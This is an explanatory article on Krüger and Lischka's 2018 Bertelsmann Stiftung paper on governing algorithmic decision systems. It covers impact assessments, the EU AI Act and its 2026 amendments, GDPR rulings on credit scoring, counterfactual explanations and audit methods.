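# "Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen": the Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2018 paper on governing algorithmic systems

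## What is the paper, and what problem did it address?

*Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* ("So that machines serve people") is a working paper about how a society can steer software that makes decisions about people or prepares such decisions. Julia Krüger and Konrad Lischka (2018) wrote it for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation in Gütersloh, Germany, and the foundation published it in May 2018. The English edition, *Machines in the Service of Humankind* (2018), followed on 15 November. Both belong to the foundation's Ethics of Algorithms project, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and studied how automated decisions affect society.

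Krüger is an independent social scientist in Berlin who works on internet policy. Lischka was deputy head of the internet desk at the news site Spiegel Online and then a consultant on digital society to the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia. He led the Ethics of Algorithms project until July 2018. He co-wrote the German edition and was one of the two people responsible for publishing it, but he had left the foundation's staff by the time the English edition appeared.

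Krüger and Lischka describe the paper as drawing on "dozens of ideas circulating" in research, civil society, business and policymaking. They collected these ideas, sorted them and noted what each still lacked. In the German preface, Lischka and his colleague Ralph Müller-Eiselt call the result a *Baukasten*, a toolkit for people who have to decide how algorithmic systems should look. The paper contains no experiments or new data. For facts about systems in use, it relies on press reports, studies by other organisations and earlier papers from the same project.

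By 2018, authorities and companies in several countries were using software to allocate school places, plan police patrols, screen job applicants and estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Lischka and Müller-Eiselt thought the public debate was misguided because people spoke as if algorithms ruled over them, or as if learning systems taught themselves what to decide. This hides who is responsible, because a person always chooses which problem to solve and what counts as success. In the paper, they ask who should make these choices and who should check the results.

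### The vocabulary

Krüger and Lischka's central term is the algorithmic decision-making (ADM) process, which covers the software and the organisation, staff and procedures that turn its output into a decision about someone. They define it this broadly because good software can still do harm when it is misused. Chicago's "Strategic Subject List", for example, estimated each person's risk of becoming involved in a crime. The city had developed it for prevention, but the police used it to investigate crimes, which an inspection of the code alone would not have revealed.

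An optimisation goal is the measurable result that a system is built to maximise or minimise. It usually stands in for something that nobody can measure directly. A social network that wants to show "relevant" posts might count comments and likes, or it might measure how long people spend reading a text or how varied the people are who share it. A computer can handle all of these measures, and each would give users a different selection of posts.

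Krüger and Lischka also distinguish two kinds of system. A decision support system advises a person who makes the decision, as when burglary forecasts help a police patrol choose its route. An automated decision-making system triggers the action itself, as when a credit score determines whether a customer may pay by invoice. The distinction matters in law because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in the same month as the German edition, gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The distinction is less clear in practice. Krüger and Lischka cite research, including a 2015 study of Polish job centres, according to which staff seldom depart from the software's recommendation, partly because justifying a different decision takes time. They therefore wanted rules on information and objection for decision support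 as well, since a person who always agrees with the software adds little protection.

The paper judges which systems matter by how much they can affect social inclusion, or *Teilhabe* in German. This means people's equal chance to take part in political decisions and their fair share in social, cultural and economic life, including schooling, work, housing and health care. The more a system can affect inclusion, the stricter the checks on it should be.

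### How strict should a check be?

To judge the strictness, Krüger and Lischka borrowed four questions from an earlier paper in the project. Does the system evaluate people? How much political and economic power does its operator have? How much do the people it evaluates depend on the result? How many people does it reach?

The original test was more elaborate. Vieth and Wagner (2017), in *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet*, proposed a score from 0 to 14. Two filter questions come first: whether there is a digital decision system at all, and whether it evaluates people. Each filter takes the value 0 or 1. Seven criteria then receive between 0 and 2 points each, in half-point steps, and the formula multiplies their sum by both filters. A spell-checker decides things digitally but does not evaluate people, so it scores 0 whatever the other answers would have been. The authors' three other worked examples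 look like this:

| Criterion | Car insurance priced by driving style | Work through online platforms | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's power, lack of competition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dependence on the service | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of users' own discretion | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| People adapt to the system | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reach | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change to the surrounding social system | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
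| Potential for discrimination | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **7.5** | **10.5** |

The score measures how large a system's effect on inclusion could be, for better or worse, not how good the system is. Vieth and Wagner meant it for ranking, so that an inspector with limited time would look at a system with 11 points before one with 3. They expressly ruled out statements such as "above 6 points a system is especially relevant". They also suggested that groups with different backgrounds score the same system and then argue about the differences between their scores.

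That caution seems right, because a single answer can decide the score. Some predictive policing systems forecast burglaries for streets rather than people, and an assessor who answered the second filter question on that basis would get 0 instead of 10.5. Krüger and Lischka adopted the questions without the points, which avoids this false precision but leaves readers with no fixed procedure for deciding whether a system needs a light check or a strict one.

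### The four action areas

The paper sorts the possible problems with algorithmic systems, and the possible responses, into four areas: the goals of a system, their implementation, the diversity of systems, and the general conditions under which people build and use them.

New York's allocation of pupils to secondary schools is the main case for the first area. Krüger and Lischka rely on a 2014 New York Times article, which reported that new software cut the number of pupils left without any school from 31,000 to 3,000 in its first year. In 2016, the city's Independent Budget Office also found that many more pupils got into schools they had asked for. The system met its own goal, but the same office found that pupils with below-average grades were ending up at schools with below-average ratings. This matched what the pupils or their parents had requested, but it put children from poor neighbourhoods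 at a disadvantage, because weaker schools and weaker grades are concentrated there. Some schools also chose applicants mainly by how close they lived.

Krüger and Lischka think the software could defensibly aim either to satisfy as many preferences as possible or to loosen the tie between a child's background and the school the child attends. Testing the program's reliability cannot settle which goal to choose, and they wanted the city to decide politically, with the families concerned taking part. The case supports that conclusion well but is weaker evidence that the software did harm. Krüger and Lischka give no figure for how strongly the old procedure had sorted pupils by grades, and they point out that wealthier families lived nearer to the better schools and that this distance shaped preferences independently of the software.

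The second area is implementation, where a system with an acceptable goal may still fail. The paper discusses a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station, in which software compared video footage with stored photographs to find people wanted by the police. Such a system should recognise as many wanted people as possible (high sensitivity) and flag as few others as possible (high specificity). If the operator of any given system sets it to accept a looser resemblance, it flags more wanted people but also more innocent ones. A better system can improve both sensitivity and specificity, but its operator will still have to trade one against the other.

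Krüger and Lischka calculate that if the software wrongly flags 1% of the roughly 160,000 passengers who use the station each day, it will raise about 1,600 false alarms daily. They chose the 1% as an illustration, and it does not come from the trial.

The number of false alarms is only half of what a police officer would want to know. The other half is how many alarms are right, and that depends on how many wanted people walk through the station. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that 10 do so each day and that the software recognises 80% of them. Then:

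share of correct alarms = 8 / (8 + 1,600) ≈ 0.5%

An officer would have to check about 200 alarms to find one wanted person. If the false alarm rate were ten times lower, at 0.1%, there would still be 160 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 21 would be right. For half of all alarms to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one passenger in 20,000. When the people sought are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. How much harm the false alarms do depends on the rest of the ADM process. Krüger and Lischka assume that each one leads to an unnecessary stop, but an officer with the time and permission to compare the two pictures first could discard many of them.

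Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Krüger and Lischka cite a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, into software that courts in several US states used to predict reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, black people had received a high risk score about twice as often as white people. Courts had used the software for years before anyone published such a check. Krüger and Lischka also write that a New York court barred the use of software for evaluating teachers because its results were "arbitrary and capricious", but according to the headline of the newspaper article they cite, the court vacated the evaluation of one teacher on Long Island.

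Diversity, the third area, concerns the range of systems, goals and operators within one field of use, not the makeup of the development team. The paper describes a hypothetical firm that trains its recruitment software to find applicants who resemble the most successful fifth of its current staff. If those people are mostly alike, the software will tend to pick similar applicants. An applicant whom one such firm rejects can try another. That option disappears if a single system comes to dominate hiring in a region or an industry, which is why Vieth and Wagner made reach one of their criteria.

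Krüger and Lischka saw two forces pushing towards such dominance. Applying finished software to one more case costs almost nothing, and a company with many users collects the feedback data it needs to improve its product, so latecomers struggle to catch up. Several competing systems would limit the damage from any one error and let people compare results. But this remedy does not suit every field. A city can hardly run rival allocations for the same school places, so a good result there depends entirely on choosing the goal well and checking the implementation.

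The fourth area, general conditions, covers the law, the competence of the state and the skills of individuals, on which the other three areas depend. The example is again New York, where the city council voted in late 2017 to set up a task force on the algorithmic systems that city agencies used. The lawyer Julia Powles, writing in The New Yorker, doubted that the task force could do its work. The public had no ready information on what the city spent on such systems, and the new law gave the city no leverage over the companies that made them. James Vacca, a council member, had already failed to get the police to explain satisfactorily how they planned patrols in the Bronx. Elected representatives cannot judge a system's goal or its errors if they cannot find out how it works.

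### Twenty profiles, mostly ideas

The longest chapter presents the proposals for each area, which range from impact assessments to a new federal agency. Each proposal opens with a profile (*Steckbrief*), a box listing its key idea, its action area, the people concerned, the bodies that could enforce it, instruments such as laws or technical standards, and its status, meaning how far anyone had developed it.

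The English edition has 20 of these profiles. In 18 of them the status consists wholly or partly of the word "idea" or "ideas":

| Action area | Profiles | Only an idea | Idea plus first steps, prototypes or models elsewhere | Status without the word "idea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Implementation | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Diversity | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| General conditions | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
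| **Total** | **20** | **10** | **8** | **2** |

This is the authors' modest estimate of how mature the field was in 2018. They added that many of the proposals needed more work to count "even as concepts worthy of debate".

The labels are rough, however, and in places too pessimistic. The profiles on correcting personal data and on individual objections are both labelled "Ideas", although their text describes rights that the General Data Protection Regulation had already created. The profile on individual objections is also identical to the one on collective action rights apart from its title, so there are slightly fewer than 20 separate proposals. The order of the proposals is uncertain too. In the German edition, Krüger and Lischka say that the proposals in each area run from the least to the most developed, but the English edition has it the other way round. The German version fits the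 first two areas better, because the first opens with a bare idea from a workshop and the second ends with civil society watchdogs, which already existed.

Those watchdogs are one of the two exceptions in the count. The other is legal analysis of existing rules and their gaps, for which the authors saw "initial approaches". They name AlgorithmWatch as their example of a working watchdog and disclose in a footnote that the Bertelsmann Stiftung was funding it.

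## Who should decide what a system is for, and who should build it?

Krüger and Lischka's five proposals on goals cover what the people who commission and build a system must write down, whom they must inform and whom they must consult. They do not recommend a goal for any of the systems they discuss, because they think that no single optimisation goal could suit school allocation, policing and hiring alike, and that social norms change too much for a fixed list. They want legislators to write goals into general laws sparingly, and name Germany's General Equal Treatment Act as a case where doing so makes sense.

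Krüger and Lischka use hiring examples to show why they would not leave technicians to decide what a system is for. An employer who wants software to find "good" applicants has to decide what counts as success. If the measure is how long people stay with the firm, the software may learn to reject women, because women are statistically more likely to leave after the birth of a child. Krüger and Lischka take this case from the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. The software would do what its makers asked, and the fault would lie in the measure that someone chose before training began.

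Lischka and Müller-Eiselt add another reason in the preface to Krüger and Lischka's German edition: despite the progress in AI, no machine has matched the human ability to set goals together with others. The English edition garbles this into nearly the opposite claim, that the human ability has failed to keep up with the progress of AI.

Procedure alone is not enough, however, because even after a model consultation, a majority could agree on a goal that harms a small group. The paper does set limits on which goals are acceptable, but they are scattered through the text. Social inclusion is itself a goal, and Krüger and Lischka would not let algorithms undo the sharing of risks in social insurance by assessing each person's risk separately. Their position is probably best read as having the law rule out some goals and leaving the choice among the rest to a regulated procedure.

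### A matrix of interests

The simplest of these procedures came out of a workshop. Anyone who develops a system would draw up a table of its possible goals, the interests behind each goal and the groups concerned. The example is software that assigns patients to hospital beds. Krüger and Lischka list four goals for it (occupancy, reimbursement by insurers, quality of care and the hospital's reputation) but leave the table itself to the reader. A first attempt might look like this:

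| Goal | Patients | Nurses and doctors | Management | Health insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High occupancy | Shorter waits for planned stays, fewer free beds in an emergency | Little slack on busy days | Fixed costs spread over more cases | Little direct interest |
| High reimbursement | Well-paid treatments come first | Pressure to favour certain cases | Higher income | Higher spending |
| High quality of care | The right ward, fewer complications | Work within their speciality | Higher cost per case | Fewer follow-up treatments to pay for |
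| Good reputation | Better care where outsiders measure it | Praise or blame for published results | More patients choose the hospital | Easier comparison of hospitals |

The software can choose different patients depending on its goal. Suppose two people need the one free bed. One is due for a hip operation, will stay five days and brings in a fixed €8,000. The other has pneumonia, will stay ten days and brings in €5,000. (These figures are invented.) The hip patient earns the hospital €1,600 per day and the pneumonia patient €500, so software that maximises reimbursement picks the hip patient. Software that maximises occupancy may prefer the longer stay if the hospital expects a quiet week. If quality of care comes first, the software has to compare how much waiting would harm each patient, and the pneumonia patient probably gets the bed.

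The matrix shows such conflicts before anyone writes code, and it may reveal groups the developers had forgotten. It does not determine how much weight each goal deserves. Krüger and Lischka also leave open who would check it for one-sidedness. Without such a check, a hospital that fills in its own matrix can omit a group or describe a financial interest as a medical one.

### Impact assessments, and what the AI Act made of them

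The matrix was meant to feed into an algorithm impact assessment. Krüger and Lischka take this idea mainly from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who modelled it on environmental impact statements. Before a large construction project, the developer describes the likely effects and the alternatives, the public can comment, and an authority takes the results into account. The procedure does not require anyone to choose the greenest option, so it suits Krüger and Lischka, who want to regulate how goals are chosen without choosing them themselves.

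Shneiderman's proposed assessment would cover a system's goals, the quality of its input data and the expected results. Krüger and Lischka wanted to add side effects on individuals, expected error rates and checks during operation, such as comparing the training data with the data the system processes in use. The operator would write the assessment, either voluntarily or under a law with penalties. Selbst's variant for predictive policing goes further by comparing several algorithms for the same task, which would let the public take part in choosing one. This comes closest to the environmental model, where alternatives are central.

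The European Union has since made a related assessment compulsory. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some practices outright and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products or systems used in listed fields such as education, employment and policing. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable:

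| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI-made child abuse material and on intimate images made without consent | 2 December 2026 | None |
| High-risk systems in listed fields | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

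The fundamental rights impact assessment is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so nobody has to carry one out until December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private companies may provide such services. The duty does not cover critical infrastructure, which, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #6* by the law firm Freshfields, includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

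Most private employers are missing from this list. The Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but an ordinary company that uses it to sort applicants doesn't have to assess how it affects the applicants' rights. Krüger and Lischka repeatedly use hiring to explain how a system can affect inclusion, so this is a large gap by their standards.

The contents differ too. A deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups this may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and what it will do if things go wrong. The deployer takes the system's purpose as given and need not compare it with alternatives. The provider covers data quality and accuracy in its technical documentation. Recital 96 suggests that deployers could involve affected groups, but the Act does not require them to.

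Krüger and Lischka's profile sets out a "public overview" of the systems in use, which the Act only partly achieves. Deployers send their results to a supervisory authority. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, though not all of its entries are open to the public, and private deployers have no such duty. The Omnibus also reduced what a provider must register when it argues that its system is not high-risk despite being in a listed field. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed legislators' decision to keep this registration at all, but it expects the less detailed entries to make systems harder to track across countries.

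The Omnibus also changes the assessment itself by letting deployers refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment or copy them in. The original Act already required the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, to supply a questionnaire for the assessment, and the questionnaire must now allow for this reuse where relevant. Reuse will save work, but it also makes it easier to finish the paperwork without asking whether the system has the right goal.

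The European Union justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities. ECNL objects in *AI Omnibus* that providers will probably rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. The law gives them a reason to, because a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Under the original Act, this exemption was to end in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

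### Getting the affected people into the room

When officials write an impact assessment alone, they still choose the system's goal themselves. Krüger and Lischka therefore wanted affected groups to take part while a system is being developed, used and evaluated. They follow the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who argues that turning a policy into code is a kind of lawmaking. If a programmer has to decide what counts as "income" in a benefits system, for example, the decision binds every claimant much as a regulation would. Citron wanted such rules published and debated, and proposed "information technology review boards" made up of experts and members of the public.

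In medicine, patients' representatives could join the organisation that runs a system, or a trustee could act for them, as already happens with some collections of genetic material. A committee of patients, doctors, hospitals and data scientists could also draw up recommendations. Krüger and Lischka report good experiences with participation in American social security but don't describe a specific case.

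"Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen" concedes that it cannot say how to involve an affected public that may be very large, or who could translate design details into questions that a lay person can judge. The difficulty is greatest when the affected people have no organisation. Job applicants, unlike patients, usually have no association, and most of them stop being applicants once they find work. In Germany, works councils elected by employees must approve a firm's guidelines for selecting staff, and since 2021 the law has expressly included guidelines that the firm draws up with the help of AI. But a works council represents people who already work at the firm, and their interests may differ from those of applicants.

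A committee's powers matter as much as its membership. A committee that can only make recommendations will have little effect if the operator has already signed a contract for the software. This is a good reason to involve people early, as Krüger and Lischka demand.

### Can a professional code do the job?

No committee can watch every small decision in a software project, so Krüger and Lischka also considered a code of ethics for the people who make these decisions. Their model was medicine, where a modern version of the Hippocratic oath opens the German doctors' professional code and clinical ethics committees discuss difficult cases. They thought three questions needed answers before anyone could copy this model.

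It is hard to say whom the code of ethics should address, because data scientists share many of the steps with statisticians, product managers and the staff who introduce the system. These groups have no common professional association or standard training, and many data scientists come from the natural sciences. It is harder to establish an ethic that people take seriously when they have only a weak sense of belonging to a profession.

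An outcome-based code of conduct for developers sets standards for results. The engineers' association IEEE, for example, wanted developers to "prioritize the maximum benefit to humanity and the natural environment". A process-based code sets duties for how people work. Krüger and Lischka prefer this type, because a developer often neither chooses the goal nor controls how a client uses the result. Their main example is a set of five principles from FAT/ML, a network of researchers on fairness in machine learning. Under four of them, developers should provide a route for complaints, explain decisions in plain language, record sources of error and let outsiders test the system. The fifth, fairness, concerns outcomes, because it requires that decisions do not differ systematically and unfairly between demographic groups. A purely process-based code would have to leave it out, which few people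 would want.

*How does a code of ethics bind anyone?* Teaching ethics at universities, the usual suggestion, does not reach people who already have jobs. A code also needs a way of dealing with new cases. Krüger and Lischka point to the German Press Council, which reviews complaints in committees and has a procedure for revising its code. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because German doctors must belong to a medical chamber and professional courts can punish violations, while a programmer who ignores a code of ethics can usually keep working.

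*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) reports an experiment on whether a code works without such sanctions. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computing, and observed no effect on their answers compared with a control group.

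This result counts against the idea that a text alone will change decisions. It is weaker evidence against the kind of code that Krüger and Lischka favoured, because people may decide differently at work than they do in written dilemmas, and because a manager or client can check whether a duty to document error rates has been met. But if the code's effect depends on someone checking, most of the benefit may come from the checks, and a law or contract could require the same documents.

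### Diversity of systems

Krüger and Lischka also wanted a variety of systems, goals and operators in each field of use, because even a well-chosen goal is only one goal. This kind of diversity does not depend on who the developers are. Five different hiring systems would add to it even if each came from a uniform team, whereas a mixed team that builds the only system on the market would not.

Krüger and Lischka's first proposal for countering the drift towards monopoly is open training data. Their example is ImageNet, a free collection of labelled photographs that researchers published in 2009. In the annual competition based on it, the winning software's recognition rate rose from 71.8% in 2010 to 97.3% in 2017. In face recognition, by contrast, the best results came from companies such as Facebook and Google, which could train on millions of their users' pictures. Publishing those pictures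 would have violated the users' privacy.

Krüger and Lischka wanted free access to data from publicly funded research and public services, and they discussed a European data pool that would include some private data. They left open whether anyone can reliably anonymise large collections of personal data, and how to prevent unwanted uses.

ImageNet supports Krüger and Lischka's case less well than it seems to, because the many groups that competed using its open data all learned from the same pictures. They mention themselves that accuracy varied considerably between skin colours. Ten systems trained on the same data can make the same errors, and then a person whom one system misjudges gains little from the other nine. Open data makes it easier to enter the market, but variety in errors and goals also requires different datasets.

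The state can also act as a customer. Public tenders often include social and environmental standards, and Krüger and Lischka wanted authorities to require auditability, impact assessments and open standards in the same way. Because the state buys so much, this could change what companies offer to everyone. They do not discuss the risk that strict tenders will reduce the number of bidders, because large suppliers can afford extensive documentation more easily than small ones. EU legislators have seen a similar problem in the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, all small and medium-sized companies may submit simplified technical documentation, and so may "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category.

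Two later developments resemble these proposals, though nothing suggests that the paper caused them. The EU's Open Data Directive of 2019 requires member states to adopt policies that make publicly funded research data open by default, with exceptions for privacy and commercial interests. In 2023, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for buying AI, and revised them in 2025. The clauses cover areas including risk management, data quality and documentation. They are voluntary, whereas Krüger and Lischka had called for binding standards.

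Krüger and Lischka's last instrument is public funding for projects that no investor would pay for. The German Prototype Fund, which the federal research ministry finances, already supported non-profit software in 2018, but it pays only for development up to a first demonstration. A working alternative to a commercial system needs money for years of operation. They suggest supporting cooperatives and non-profit companies, and cite the Wikimedia and Mozilla foundations as proof that such operators can last.

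### What if nobody sets the goal in advance?

All these proposals assume that someone commissions a system for a task and that people can discuss the task before the system exists. Krüger and Lischka argue that this holds even for machine learning, because people still choose the goal, the data and the basic model. They define "strong" AI as a system that would solve problems nobody specified in advance, set its own optimisation goals and select its own training data, and they treat it as fiction or a research aim.

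General-purpose models fit only part of this definition. People use the same model to translate letters, write programs and summarise case files, so it solves problems that nobody specified when they built it, without having to choose its own goals or data. The developer still sets goals in training, but these are broad, such as predicting text or giving answers that people rate highly. The goal that matters to a job applicant may be set only when a personnel officer pastes 50 applications into a chat window and asks for the best five. Nobody drew up a matrix of interests for that request, and the employer may not know that the officer made it.

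The AI Act's definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu prints with its *Article 27*, covers "explicit or implicit objectives", so the law still applies to a system without a stated goal. Developers of general-purpose models must document the model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content, whatever the model is for. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the 2026 changes left these duties in force.

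The high-risk rules, by contrast, still depend largely on a system's intended purpose. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then help the new one with documentation, known weaknesses and technical access. It can avoid this by stating clearly that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case the new provider still has all the duties but may lack the information to fulfil them.

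The new bans on sexual images take another approach. They cover systems made to produce such images, but also systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". This second category depends on what a system can predictably do, whether or not anyone intended it. That suits general-purpose models better than asking about goals, but it works most easily for results that are almost always wrong. Ranking applicants is harder to judge this way, because its legitimacy depends on how and why an employer does it.

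Part of Krüger and Lischka's approach still works for general models because they define an ADM process broadly enough to include the organisation around the software. An authority or company could draw up the matrix for each use of a model, decide which uses to permit and record the standing instructions. Article 27 also makes the deployer responsible for the assessment it requires. But the developer has already made choices about what the model refuses, how cautious it is and whose ratings it learned from, and these carry over into every use. A hospital cannot set them and usually cannot find out what they were. Hospitals that give the same model different instructions for different goals may therefore still share the same errors.

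## How were outsiders to inspect, challenge and supervise systems?

Anyone who wants to contest a decision must first know that software played a part in it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires operators to disclose this and explain the logic involved, but the duty is firm only for decisions that a computer makes alone. Krüger and Lischka wanted the same duty for systems that advise a person, which are far more common.

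They also saw promise in the "data letter", an idea from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Companies and authorities would regularly write to people about the data held on them, including internal customer categories and guesses about their preferences. Under the GDPR, people usually have to ask for such details.

### When does advice count as a decision?

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since closed part of this gap. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners made the decisions.

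The Court held that a credit agency's production of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain it, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with safeguards allows it or the person explicitly consents.

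The ruling covers credit scores that lenders almost always follow, but its reach beyond them is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the result depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU set no percentage. Suppose staff at a job centre follow their software in 95 cases out of 100. The Court's reasoning suggests that the software decides, but its argument about gaps in protection concerned an agency that scored customers for a bank, whereas a job centre both runs the software and makes the decision. A jobseeker would also have to show how often staff overrule the software, and probably only the job centre could find that out.

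The AI Act deals more directly with systems that advise human decision-makers. Organisations that use high-risk systems in the listed fields will have to tell the people concerned that they do, even if the system only helps a person decide. People significantly affected by such a decision will be able to ask what role the system played. Both rights depend on the high-risk rules that start in December 2027.

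The GDPR's own provision may also change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it, and EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text that emerged in the Council of the EU in March appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### Counterfactual explanations

A right to information is of little use if the answer is a page of formulas. Krüger and Lischka therefore took up a 2017 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell for counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation states the smallest change in a person's data that would have produced the outcome the person wanted. The operator does not have to reveal the whole system to provide it.

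Suppose that a bank grants a loan from 50 points upwards and calculates:

score = 2 × monthly income in hundreds of euros + 3 × years in the current job − 10 × late payments in the past two years

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has been in her job for four years and has paid one bill late. Her score is 40 + 12 − 10 = 42, so the bank refuses. She would have got the loan with €400 more a month (50 points), with three more years in her job (51) or without the late payment (52).

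All three explanations are true, but the formula cannot be used to tell which change is smallest, because euros and years have no common scale. Krüger and Lischka report that the most helpful explanation is probably the one that names the change a person could make soonest. If the late payment happened 20 months ago, the applicant only has to wait a little over four months. If the bank mentioned only her income, its explanation would be true but would advise her poorly.

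The example also illustrates their doubts about the method. If the late payment really belonged to someone with the same name, an explanation about income would hide the error. If the bank deducted five points from everyone in a certain district, each of these applicants would need €250 more in monthly income than a similar person elsewhere, but an explanation of their own case would not tell them that.

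Krüger and Lischka also asked who would check the explanation, since it comes from other software that may itself be secret or faulty. A later Austrian case supports this concern. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough, yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that to check the agency's account she needed the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year.

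The CJEU did not go that far. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), confirms that people can demand an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. In the judgment, the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any discrepancy between the actual rating and the one it had disclosed.

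An operator that claims trade secrets must now show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. This resembles what Krüger and Lischka call qualified transparency, meaning disclosure to a closed group of experts bound to secrecy. But the Court's rule starts with one person's request, while they wanted experts to examine whole systems.

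### How an audit works

For a fairly simple system, Krüger and Lischka favour inspecting the components. They follow the computer scientist Katharina Zweig's list of the stages at which errors can arise. An auditor checks the algorithm's design and implementation, how the developers turned a vague aim into something measurable, and which data they selected. The auditor then checks the training, how staff use the results, and any later revisions. The operator has to disclose all of this, at least to the auditor.

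COMPAS, the court software that ProPublica investigated, is one of their examples of a system simple enough for this. It calculates scores from a questionnaire, but the weights of the answers were secret. The journalists therefore compared scores with what people later did, which is how they found that false alarms were more common among black people. The maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for black and white people. Both statements can be true, as these invented figures show:

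| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| People with a high score | 500 | 200 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| High scorers among those who do not reoffend | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

A high score indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one. By 2017, researchers had proved that these two standards of fairness generally conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates. Krüger and Lischka do not discuss this problem. An auditor can measure both quantities, but someone else has to decide which one matters, which is a question about the system's goal.

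A system is hard to inspect when many programmers have each written a part of it, or when it has learned its rules from data. Auditors can then test its inputs and outputs. For example, they might send an employer's software hundreds of pairs of job applications that differ only in the name, and compare the answers. They can also try extreme values or random input. Krüger and Lischka cite the physicist and data scientist Andreas Dewes, who argues that no single test is enough.

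A search engine's inputs include everything the company knows about the user, which an auditor cannot easily imitate. Before the 2017 German federal election, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decisions, therefore asked real users to share their Google results. Readers of Spiegel Online and daily newspapers, among others, installed a browser extension that automatically submitted their results for 16 search terms, mostly the names of leading politicians and parties. If Google strongly personalised its results, people would see different lists for the same term.

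Up to 600 people a day donated data. The researchers found little sign of strong personalisation, though results varied by region, for example by including locally active groups. They acknowledged that their sample was not representative. Volunteers who read similar news sites may be more alike than the general population, so the study cannot rule out larger differences between other users. The study is also better evidence about the 16 search terms it covered than about Google search as a whole. Krüger and Lischka concluded that donations are too slow and too unrepresentative to replace access to the operator's data, and that the law should require operators to allow standardised research in some fields.

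Some systems suit neither method. The United States allocates some visas by lottery and keeps both the applicants' data and the program secret. Nobody can tell from one list of winners whether the draw was random. Krüger and Lischka cite work by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who propose building the proof into the procedure. In a simple version, the authority publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its program and of the random starting number before the draw. An inspector later checks that the draw used that program and number.

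### Labels for data

An audit of the program can miss faults in the data. Krüger and Lischka imagine a firm that studies which of its employees had successful careers between the 1970s and 1990s. Most of the successful employees were men who had done military service, and none had a certificate in Scrum, a newer method of managing projects. Even if every record is correct, a model trained on this data would favour veterans and ignore a useful qualification. The GDPR's right to correct one's own data does not help when the records are accurate.

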